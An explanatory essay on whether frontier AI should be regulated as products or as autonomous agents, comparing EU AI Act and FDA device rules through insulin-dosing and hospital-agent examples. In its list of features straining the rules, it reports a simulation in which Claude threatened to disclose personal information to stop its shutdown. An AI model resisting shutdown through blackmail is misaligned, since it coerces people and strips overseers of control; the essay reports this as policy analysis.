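# Regulating frontier AI models as software products or as autonomous agents

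## Products, agents and the features of frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train them, sell access to them and use them in their own work. Governments can regulate them in two broad ways, which can be combined. The product approach treats a model, or the software around it, as a manufactured item for sale, like a car or a pacemaker. The maker declares what the item is for, shows that it is safe for that purpose and is responsible for its defects. The agent approach treats the system more like a new employee, with rules about what it may do, who supervises it and how it must behave while it works.

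Most of the law in force is based on product regulation. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 and August 2028. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that lawmakers took the Act's central procedure from EU product safety legislation and wrote the Act before AI agents were widely used. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software with a medical purpose as a medical device.

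### One model in three places

A foundation model is trained broadly enough to serve as the base of many different applications. EU law calls this a general-purpose AI model. Frontier models are the few most capable foundation models. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) match them to the AI Act's category of models "with systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The category covers models whose training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and any others that the European Commission designates.

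A model is of little use without an application, which adds a screen to type into, standing instructions and perhaps a database. Similarly, under *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the AI Act, a model becomes part of an "AI system" only once somebody adds further components, such as a user interface.

An AI agent is a system of this kind that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with tools, under limited human supervision. Nannini and colleagues list five traits. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks; uses outside tools such as databases, browsers and code interpreters; carries out intermediate steps without asking for approval of each; changes things in the world, such as by sending an email or making a payment; and adjusts its plan to the results. They regard the tools as the critical difference between an agent and a bare language model.

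Suppose one company trains a frontier model that is used in three places. A man with diabetes asks the company's general chat service how much extra insulin to take before dinner. A medical software firm buys access to the same model and builds it into an app that calculates insulin doses. A hospital uses the model to run an agent that reads patient records, orders tests and messages patients.

In EU law, the underlying model in all three cases is a general-purpose AI model, and its developer owes the duties that go with such models. Under the definitions in the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, the chat service is a "general-purpose AI system". The company that trained the model offers this system under its own name, so it is also the system's provider and owes the duties of both roles. The software firm is the provider of the insulin app. The hospital is the deployer of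 its agent because it uses the agent under its own authority. The man at home is not a deployer because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* gives the preliminary view that the Act's definitions of a system and a model are enough to cover them. Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent built on another company's model therefore involves two regulatory objects, the system and the model, possibly provided by different companies.

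American medical device law treats the same example differently. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, reports that the FDA expects manufacturers to evaluate the finished device rather than the foundation model inside it. For agents, whether device law applies can depend on the individual function. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Hall Render, says that care coordination, clinical documentation and patient outreach may fall outside the FDA's authority, while a function that controls another device or takes clinically significant action may fall within it. Device law could therefore cover some of the hospital agent's test orders but not its messages, even though the same model produces both.

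### How the two kinds of rule work

Product regulation follows a fixed order, reflected in the definitions in Article 3 of the EU AI Act. It starts with an item and an identifiable provider, who states the item's intended purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Before a high-risk system first becomes available on the EU market, the provider must demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements, a step called conformity assessment. The provider then collects experience from real use and corrects problems, recalling the system if necessary. A later change that the first assessment did not foresee is a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

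The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a vague purpose leaves no firm standard to test against and no clear baseline for judging a change. Where the purpose is clear, the method has a great practical advantage because a regulator can examine one item once instead of checking every copy. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, this assumes that the item has a boundary at the moment of deployment, that its risks stay roughly stable, and that the parties have distinct roles.

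Rules for actors start from a different problem, which is that nobody can list in advance everything a competent person will do at work. A hospital, for example, checks a junior doctor's training, limits which systems she can access, and has a senior colleague countersign her riskier decisions, rather than approving each sentence she says or writes. It also expects her to meet her professional duties, and it keeps records that a board can later use to work out what happened. The main elements of this approach are competence, permission, supervision, conduct and accountability.

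Several proposals carry these parts over to AI. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes the AI AGENT Act, a bill that US Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026. It would require consumer agents to keep records of their actions and to have authorisation from the user that is documented, limited in scope and revocable. The survey also covers a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law and AI and several coauthors, who want developers of agents for high-stakes settings to build them to refuse illegal actions, even when breaking the law would serve the person they work for. O'Keefe's group would place this duty of conduct directly on the agent, without necessarily making it a legal person.

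Accountability is the hardest part of professional regulation to apply to AI agents. Doctors know they can lose their licence and income, but an agent has neither to lose. Any sanction therefore has to fall on a person or a company, and someone has to decide which.

### Why medicine is the test case

Medicine is where product regulation should be best able to handle frontier models. The FDA already sorts devices into three risk classes, and it has worked on AI for longer than most regulators. Covington's lawyers trace that work from a discussion paper in 2019 to an action plan in 2021. From 2020 the agency also authorised devices together with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists later changes that the maker may make without a new application. Congress supplied an explicit legal basis for these plans only years later. Medicine also has a firmer standard for judging errors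 than most other uses of a chatbot, because clinicians can usually agree on whether, for example, an insulin dose was wrong.

All that experience, however, comes from narrower software. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in a regulated way. Its report came after the FDA opened the subject in August 2026 with *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper that asks for comments and sets no policy. Medicine therefore shows how well-developed product rules are meant to work and where regulators expect trouble, but not yet how a frontier model fares under them.

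Although the agency regulates products, one of its ideas for software that converses is based on how society assesses doctors. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Adrienne Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, describes an assessment of competence before release, modelled on medical training, licensure and supervised practice. Lenz is not convinced that this is new, because the two proposed stages, benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical conditions, are close to the verification and validation that device makers already do.

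### Seven features that strain the rules

The difficulty with frontier models is not one property but several, and they do not all press on the same part of a rulebook.

1. Their purpose is open-ended. The model behind the insulin app also drafts leases and explains the French Revolution. Ask what the product is for, and the app's maker has a clear answer while the model's developer has hardly any.

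2. Their outputs vary. Hall Render's summary of the FDA paper mentions open-ended inputs and different outputs from similar prompts. The man with diabetes might get a polite refusal on Monday and a number of units on Tuesday. No tester can try every question, so a test result is a sample of behaviour and never a full inspection.

3. They change after release. Hall Render lists the parts that can move: the model, the prompts, the way the system looks up information, the guardrails, the logic that ties the components together and the interface. The maker of the insulin app could leave its own code alone and still find that the app gives different answers, because the model's developer has shipped an update.

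4. They act in many steps, with tools. The hospital agent reads a record, finds an old potassium result, orders a new test, interprets it and writes to the patient. Each step may look sensible while the trajectory, the whole sequence of steps, ends badly. A check on single outputs would pass it.

5. They sometimes pursue goals, or behave in ways, that nobody intended. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and at one point offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. In a separate simulation of a company, Claude learned from internal emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. The simulation shows that such conduct can occur and gives no measure of how often it would occur in a real office.

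6. Responsibility spreads over many firms. Behind the hospital agent stand the developer of the model, the vendor that built the agent, the hospital, and the companies whose tools the agent calls. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the toolmakers are neither model providers nor system providers under the AI Act, which leaves their part mostly to private contracts.

7. Developers use them in-house before any sale. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, cite the estimate of Anthropic's chief executive that AI generates about 90 per cent of the company's code. Internal versions often run with fewer safeguards and wider access than customers get, including, in some cases, the ability to start training runs.

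The seventh feature challenges a basic, easily overlooked assumption of product law. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators inherited from product markets the belief that development ends before deployment begins, that risk comes from outside use, and that duties attach at market entry. Yet *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. EU law is unclear about whether duties apply to this internal use. Under Recital 97, the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk, but the same paragraph has duties begin when a model reaches the market and exempts models used before then only for research, development and prototyping. The recital could be read either way for a company that uses its unreleased model to write the next one. In principle, rules for actors cover internal use more easily, because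 a duty to supervise an agent can apply wherever the agent works, even if no one has sold it.

### Two opposed starting positions

One camp holds that AI is software with a responsible maker, whatever the software does. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a model bill for US states, puts this view most plainly. The bill would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. It would never be a defence that the model "acted on its own". The reasoning is that the developer alone decides on the design, training data, testing and safety mechanisms, and so is the party that can prevent harm. Another argument for the bill is that excusing developers because a system is autonomous would give companies a reason to build less predictable systems.

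Some legal scholars agree that AI is less of a break with the past than it looks. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) criticises the "technological exceptionalism" of colleagues who consider AI uniquely disruptive, and concludes that existing liability law needs adjusting more than replacing.

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, grants that today's systems are products. With an ordinary tool, the user is responsible for harm from misuse, and the developer is responsible for harm from advertised use. But Leicht writes that "the more autonomous an agent is, the less we can effectively ascribe responsibility". He expects some agents to go rogue, some to serve many users at once, and some to have instructions too vague for them to represent anyone in particular. He also borrows an objection from the policy writer Dean Ball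 to strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even after taking reasonable care. The objection is that such a rule improves conduct only where the developer can reduce the risk, and nobody can foresee in detail what an agent will do.

Leicht has three more complaints, which do not depend on autonomy:

- Product rules count harms and give no credit for benefits, though the skill that makes a model a good tutor may also make it useful to a criminal.
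- They examine one item at a time and miss what builds up across society. If smartphones damaged teenagers' mental health, no check on a single phone or app would have caught it.
- They do not reach models that a developer uses internally.

He wants governments to turn to what goes into AI: the companies that build it, and control over data, computing power and models. He accepts that the resulting harms would include some scams, some lost jobs and some crimes that become easier to commit.

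The argument about broken links is weaker than it first appears because it combines two questions that law often separates, whether anyone can foresee an agent's particular acts and whether anyone should be held responsible for them. Employers are held responsible for their employees' acts even though they cannot predict every one. Similarly, a hospital could be held responsible for choosing to let an agent order tests or for giving it vague instructions. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent has escaped every operator's control, though even then somebody trained the model.

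Leicht's argument weakens the case for checking products before sale. Identifying a manufacturer settles who may have to pay, but it doesn't help an inspector decide which of an agent's countless possible trajectories to examine. The two sides are also less directly opposed than their titles suggest. The model bill relies on lawsuits after harm and adds no premarket review, and Leicht doesn't propose a rulebook for agents. He would monitor the company that trained the model rather than certify the insulin app or write a list of permissions for the hospital's agent.

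## Intended use as the condition for regulation

A regulator can inspect the insulin app only if product law covers it. In both the United States and the European Union, that depends mainly on intended use, the purpose for which the maker offers the product, and much less on what the software can do. Medical device law therefore covers a basic calculator that a company sells for working out insulin doses, but may not cover a frontier model that calculates them well.

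### The American test

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Products that work mainly through chemical action in the body are usually drugs. To establish intent, the FDA looks at labels, advertising, the seller's other statements and the circumstances of sale, so advertising that a product manages diabetes can establish intent even if the label doesn't mention the disease.

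In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition through the 21st Century Cures Act. They include software for hospital administration, many electronic patient records, and apps that encourage a healthy lifestyle without any connection to disease. Congress also excluded some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians make decisions about patients. The software must meet four conditions:

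1. It does not analyse a medical image or a signal such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It advises a health professional rather than a patient.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

An app that tells patients how much insulin to take does not meet the conditions because it advises patients. For a language model that advises doctors, the condition that is hard to meet is that the doctor can check the recommendation. Such a model can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it arrived at its answer. A doctor could still check the recommendation if the software showed the guideline and the patient data behind it, but a busy doctor may accept the answer without taking the time to check.

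The FDA revised its guidance on these boundaries in January 2026. It said it would not enforce device requirements against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its earlier guidance had favoured software that offered a list of options. The revised guidance on general wellness also keeps more wearable sensors out of device review, including some that estimate blood pressure or glucose, if the maker offers them for general health and not for managing a disease. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that the rules for AI software that does count as a device have not changed.

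The FDA therefore regulates devices, not generative AI as such. Commercial chatbots are currently outside its remit, and so are some products much closer to medicine. In 2024 Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that turns users' readings into personal wellness recommendations. The company said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA. An app that used the same readings to tell a patient how much insulin to inject would be a device, even if it ran on the same AI model.

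Regulating by intended use also affects what companies build. Levy Friedman describes most generative AI tools in health as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Their makers keep to administrative work and similar tasks until the agency explains what it will require.

### What the FDA cleared when it cleared UpDoc

UpDoc, made by a Californian company of the same name, is the closest real counterpart to the insulin app. FDA's database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), shows that the agency received the 510(k) application on 29 September 2025 and cleared it 85 days later, on 23 December. In such an application, the maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market, known as the predicate.

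The indication, the formal statement of what a device is for and for whom, is narrow. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, UpDoc gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions for taking insulin, based on a treatment plan that a healthcare provider has specified. It requires a prescription and is not for people with type 1 diabetes. The predicate is d-Nav, Hygieia's insulin dosing system, which has the same intended use. Both are in class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk classes, under a regulation that the agency uses for drug dose calculators, although its official title concerns calculators that predict lung function.

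UpDoc has a web portal for clinicians, a phone app for patients and a cloud application, which contains a Conversation Service (also called the UpDoc Agent) and a Clinical Service. Patients can speak or type to the agent to report glucose readings, meals, symptoms and the insulin they have taken. The cloud application then computes the next instruction from settings the clinician has chosen: insulin type, starting and maximum doses, glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose.

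The company's summary, included with the FDA (2025) clearance letter, describes further limits. A dose changes by at most 20 per cent at a time unless the clinician sets a different limit. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The company says UpDoc does not interpret or diagnose symptoms.

UpDoc did not need a clinical trial. The company submitted software tests, a risk analysis, a cybersecurity assessment and usability studies with patients and clinicians. That makes sense under the 510(k) route, because UpDoc had the same intended use as d-Nav, and the remaining question was whether the differences, mainly conversational data entry and the handling of symptoms, raised new safety concerns.

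Neither document gives an error rate for the conversation, but a mistake there could still affect the dose. Suppose a patient says "one fifteen" and the agent records a fasting glucose of 150. If the target range is 80 to 130, the agent has recorded a normal reading as a high one. The calculator would then correctly apply the doctor's rule to the wrong number and might raise the next dose.

The FDA also authorised a PCCP for UpDoc. The decision summary refers to six categories of change but lists five, the same number the company gives. These are default settings and clinical definitions, new insulin products, extra dosing features such as carbohydrate counting, changes to the interface, and new ways of entering data. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. None of the listed categories mentions changes to any model behind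 the conversation.

Neither document mentions a language model. That description comes from the company, UpDoc (2026), which announced the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models" in a press release six months after the clearance. The law firm Steptoe explains in *The FDA cleared its first patient facing LLM* that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm determines the dose. Yet a spokesperson for the US health department later told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and none that used generative AI.

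These statements can be reconciled in at least two ways. The agency may classify UpDoc by the dosing function it reviewed, or the version it reviewed may not have relied on a language model. The public documents do not establish which explanation is correct. They do show that the FDA cleared a dose calculator that patients can talk to, which is a much narrower finding than that a language model can manage diabetes. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, similarly describes the product as bounded insulin software, not a general-purpose AI doctor.

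UpDoc's description of its business is broader than its FDA clearance. The law firm McGuireWoods reports in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* that UpDoc presents its platform as a way for clinicians to deploy AI agents that connect to health records and carry out various care tasks. Some of those tasks may not need clearance. But the FDA's letter requires a new application for any major change in intended use, so the insulin clearance does not cover whatever else the company sells under the same name.

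### The European test

The EU AI Act covers far more than medicine, but it also relies on a system's intended purpose. Most of its substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an AI agent is not high-risk merely because it is an agent. Article 6 sets out two ways for a system to become high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explains them in the most detail.

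The EU AI Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk through existing product law. Annex I lists EU legislation on products such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. Whether medical software needs this assessment mostly depends on its class under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge* explains that AI devices in classes IIa, IIb and III are high-risk, while most class I devices, and devices that a health institution makes for its own use, are not.

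The product route depends only partly on the maker's stated purpose. The European Commission says that a component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, and gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. This AI is meant to save energy, but it is still a safety component if a fault could cause carbon monoxide to form. The test applies only to parts of products that the listed laws already cover, so it can apply to a gas appliance's software but not to a chatbot on its own.

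The other way is through Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the first test is only whether the intended purpose includes a listed use. Adding a human reviewer does not change the result, because human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status. The American exclusion is almost the reverse, since a doctor's ability to check the software's recommendation helps to take the software out of device law.

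Under Article 6(3), the provider can exempt a listed system that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for an assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself but, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

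The draft is also meant to stop companies from splitting a sensitive job into harmless-looking parts. If several components together influence a decision about a person, the European Commission would classify them as one system, and it explicitly applies this rule to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A module that only sorts documents could be exempt on its own but lose the exemption as part of an agent that decides who receives a benefit.

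The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU completed in June 2026, amended the AI Act to delay its high-risk duties. It moved the duties for systems listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

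The guidelines are still a draft. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. There was no sign of one by early December. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities are likely to follow the guidelines.

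### When "anything" is the intended purpose

A law based on purpose is hard to apply to a general chat service, because the provider could argue that the service has no particular purpose and therefore no high-risk one. In its draft, the European Commission rejects that argument. It would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently exclude those uses, especially where the system is capable of them and the provider could reasonably foresee them.

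A restriction in the terms of service may not be enough to avoid this. A provider might prohibit recruitment decisions in its terms while its website shows a manager using the service to rank applicants. Under the draft, the whole presentation counts, and the provider must describe any limits clearly and consistently across its materials. Adam Leon Smith, one of Nannini's co-authors, treats the passage as a consequential clarification in his commentary, *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* (2026). DLA Piper calls it in effect a presumption and warns that many providers advertise uses in recruitment and public administration that touch on the Annex III list.

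DLA Piper also says that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose. This seems inconsistent with the Act, which defines the term as the use that the provider intends. The user's choice matters instead under Article 25. A business or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

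The rule on changed purposes fits awkwardly with the draft's treatment of general systems, because together they can let a seller shift responsibility to its customer by excluding high-risk uses. Suppose a company sells a writing assistant and credibly excludes recruitment in all its materials. An employer that nevertheless uses it to rank applicants has changed the purpose and becomes a provider. If the seller had instead advertised the assistant for every kind of office work, the system would already be high-risk under the draft. The rule on changed purposes covers only systems that were not already high-risk, so the original seller would owe the provider's duties. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify when responsibility shifts.

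### The three deployments under both tests

A man with diabetes who asks a general chat service for an insulin dose gets little protection from either system of rules. In the United States, device law does not cover the service as long as the company offers it for general use and not for diagnosis or treatment. The exclusion for decision support does not apply, because the man is not a health professional.

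In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation also requires a medical purpose, and the Commission's draft says that the AI Act does not bring new products under the existing product laws. A broadly advertised chat service could still be high-risk under Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, but not advice to patients at home about their insulin. The provider could therefore owe high-risk duties because its service can rank job applicants, even though the insulin advice that might put someone in hospital played no part in the classification.

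The insulin app clearly meets both tests. In the United States, it is a device because it calculates a treatment dose for patients. In the EU, device law already applies to it. Software that informs treatment decisions is generally in class IIa or higher, which requires an outside assessment and makes the app high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028.

The hospital's agent is the difficult case because American device law can cover its test orders without covering its messages, and may not cover all of its work on tests. If the agent suggests a potassium test to a doctor and shows the old result that prompted the suggestion, it might qualify as decision support, which the law excludes. If it orders the test itself, it is no longer just advising a professional, and the exclusion becomes much harder to claim. Two versions of the same agent could have a different legal status because only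 one needs a doctor's approval before ordering a test.

Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft classifies a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk, even if it makes no clinical assessment. Tools for managing appointments are not high-risk. If an agent does both as part of one process, the rule on combined systems would probably make the whole agent high-risk. If it also gives clinical guidance about individual patients, it may have to comply with medical device law as well.

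Regulation also depends on who built the agent. A medical agent that a hospital develops for its own use may avoid high-risk status under the product route, though not under the Annex III list. If the hospital buys a scheduling agent and reconfigures it to rank emergency patients, the hospital may become the provider under Article 25 and take on duties it did not expect when it signed the contract.

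A statement of purpose is therefore a poor starting point for classifying an agent. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers begin with an inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They observe that most agents have similar designs but very different legal obligations. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, for example, while one that writes and tests code usually has lighter obligations under the Act. The hospital would see from an inventory that its "patient communication assistant" also decides who sees a doctor first.

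### Does the wrong product get regulated?

One objection to regulating by intended use is that it gives a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny a reason to make its product more general and its promises vaguer. Under medical device law, a company that restricts a model to one task, requires a prescription and studies how patients use it is subject to regulation, while a company that lets anyone ask the same model anything is not.

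People use general chatbots for health. At a 2025 FDA advisory committee meeting, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health, according to MedTech Dive. He added that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. His proposal would base regulation on how people use a chatbot rather than on what its maker says it is for.

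Defenders of product law can answer that narrowing a general model's intended use is what makes it safe enough to use. A regulator can set a pass mark for calculating the next insulin dose for an adult with type 2 diabetes under a doctor's plan, but not for answering every medical question. It then doesn't need to decide whether the model would make a good doctor. UpDoc is an example. Its language model, if it uses one for conversation, collects the information, while the doctor sets the rules, a fixed algorithm does the arithmetic, and an unexpected symptom stops the process.

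If every chatbot were treated as a medical device, a provider might block health questions altogether, because it could not prove that its service was safe for every disease a user might mention. This would protect a user who was about to follow bad dosing advice, but it would also stop someone without a doctor from learning that extreme thirst can be a sign of diabetes.

The defence is convincing for the app, but it does not justify ignoring the chatbot. Some people may use the unregulated chatbot because they have no prescription for the regulated app. Lawmakers could require general services to handle foreseeable health questions safely without subjecting them to medical device certification. The Commission's draft already accounts for foreseeable uses, but only those on the Annex III list. Covering insulin advice would need a separate rule or an addition to that list, which the Commission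 can propose through a delegated act if the AI Act's conditions are met.

The defence is also weaker for agents than for UpDoc, because a narrow purpose does not guarantee a narrow range of actions. UpDoc has both, since it deals with one treatment and its dosing follows a fixed calculation. A hospital could give its agent an equally narrow purpose, such as following up abnormal potassium results, and still let it search records, choose tests, contact patients and decide when to involve a doctor. A short statement of intended use would then cover many different courses of action.

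## Sorting systems by risk and by autonomy

Once a product falls under device law or the AI Act's high-risk rules, regulators must still decide how strictly to treat it. An app that stores blood pressure readings does not need the same review as one that diagnoses strokes. Established schemes therefore sort software mainly by how much harm a wrong answer could do, while newer schemes for AI agents sort systems by how far they act without a person. The ranking of the chat service, the insulin app and the hospital agent depends on the scheme.

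### The international matrix for medical software

The common reference is *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. Its scheme covers software as a medical device (SaMD), which has its own medical purpose and is not part of a hardware device. It sorts this software into categories based on two factors.

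One factor is the patient's condition. In a critical condition, accurate or timely treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. In a serious condition, a mistake could lead to an unnecessary procedure or lasting harm, but treatment can usually wait long enough to give the user a chance to notice the error. A non-serious condition changes slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

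The other factor is how people use the software's information. Information used to treat or diagnose leads to action immediately or soon. Information used to drive clinical management aids treatment or diagnosis, or guides the choice of the next test. Information used to inform clinical management presents options or collected facts without prompting early action.

| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
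|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the greatest potential impact on patients. Two of IMDRF's examples illustrate the second factor. Category IV includes software that determines whether a skin lesion is malignant, while category III includes software that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth to supplement a clinician's other information.

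IMDRF places an app that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin in category II, as an aid to treating a serious condition. But it also classifies software for a serious condition as if the condition were critical when lay users have no specialist support. An app that works from a doctor's plan would therefore stay in category II, but one that patients use alone would seem to belong in category III.

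Software with several uses takes the highest category that applies to any of them. A chatbot offered for diagnosing every illness would be in category IV even if most people asked it about hay fever. But the category depends on the maker's statement of use, so a chatbot with no declared medical purpose has no category. IMDRF also gives each software module in a larger system its own category. For an agent built from many modules, that is almost the opposite of the European Commission's draft rule on combined systems.

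IMDRF recognises that safety also depends on how well users can spot a wrong output and how transparent the method is, but neither affects the category. The matrix also has no separate factor for how independently the software acts.

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) partly fills that gap. It supplements the 2014 matrix without replacing it, and also covers software inside hardware devices. Among the features it suggests that makers describe are four degrees of autonomy:

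- Non-autonomous: a person considers the output when making a decision.
- Supervised: the output takes effect without approval, but a person watches and can stop the software.
- Conditionally autonomous: the software acts alone in some cases, for example by clearing normal findings itself and sending abnormal ones to a clinician.
- Autonomous: the output affects care without anyone stepping in.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) does not assign a risk category to any of these degrees of autonomy, so each country's regulator must decide what changes, if anything, when software no longer needs a person's approval to act.

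Risk normally combines the probability of harm with its severity, but there is no broad agreement on how to estimate how often software will fail. In its 2025 document, IMDRF makes the unusual suggestion of setting the probability of failure to 1 and estimating the other factors. For the insulin app, this means assuming that it will give a wrong dose and then asking how likely the patient or doctor is to catch it.

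### Classes with legal force

IMDRF's categories bind nobody. In the United States, the law sorts devices into three classes according to the controls needed to make them reasonably safe and effective:

- Class I devices, such as bandages, must follow general rules on labelling, manufacturing and reporting. Most need no review before sale.
- Class II devices usually need 510(k) clearance, the comparison with an existing product that UpDoc went through. The FDA can add special controls for a type of device, such as particular tests.
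- Class III devices include many implants that keep people alive. They generally need premarket approval, for which the maker must show with evidence about the device itself, usually including clinical trials, that it is safe and effective.

American law puts a new kind of device in class III by default because it has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can request De Novo classification, which moves the device to class I or II and lets later products use it as a predicate. A generative AI device could therefore start in class III because it is new, even if it is not especially dangerous. UpDoc avoided this because it had a predicate.

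The EU has four classes of medical device, and Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation determines the class of most software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious decline in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible decline. Software that monitors the body's processes is in class IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I. A strict reader could put an insulin app in class III because an overdose can kill, even though IMDRF puts its example of such an app in the second-lowest of its four categories.

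In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Rule 11. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the proposal's wider aim as faster access to safe and innovative devices. According to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), a Commission official said the new rule should bring the risk classes closer to IMDRF's matrix and keep software with little effect on patients out of the high classes. She added that it was "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words".

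Specialists disagree about what the new wording would do. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal* (2025) expects some software to move to a lower class and no longer need an outside assessment. A speaker quoted in RAPS's *MedCon* said software might start in class I and move up only if certain exceptions apply. But Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* says the same amendments would leave almost all medical software in class IIa or higher. *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, by the industry association COCIR, blames terms such as "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing", which it considers too open to interpretation.

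The disagreement matters beyond device law because high-risk status under the AI Act mostly follows the device class, so a lower class could free software from both sets of duties. The Council of the EU (2026) reports that Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. The current Rule 11 applies until the EU agrees on a final text.

### The FDA's grid for generative AI

In a discussion paper of August 2026, the FDA suggests another way to rank medical AI. The paper has no legal force, and the FDA calls it neither draft nor final guidance. The agency also leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches it describes. It accepted comments until 19 October 2026, and Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years.

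The grid scores each function of a device on two axes, one for how independently the function acts and one for how bad a wrong output would be. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the activity axis:

1. Non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke.
2. Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
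3. Action under the supervision of a health professional.
4. Fully autonomous action.

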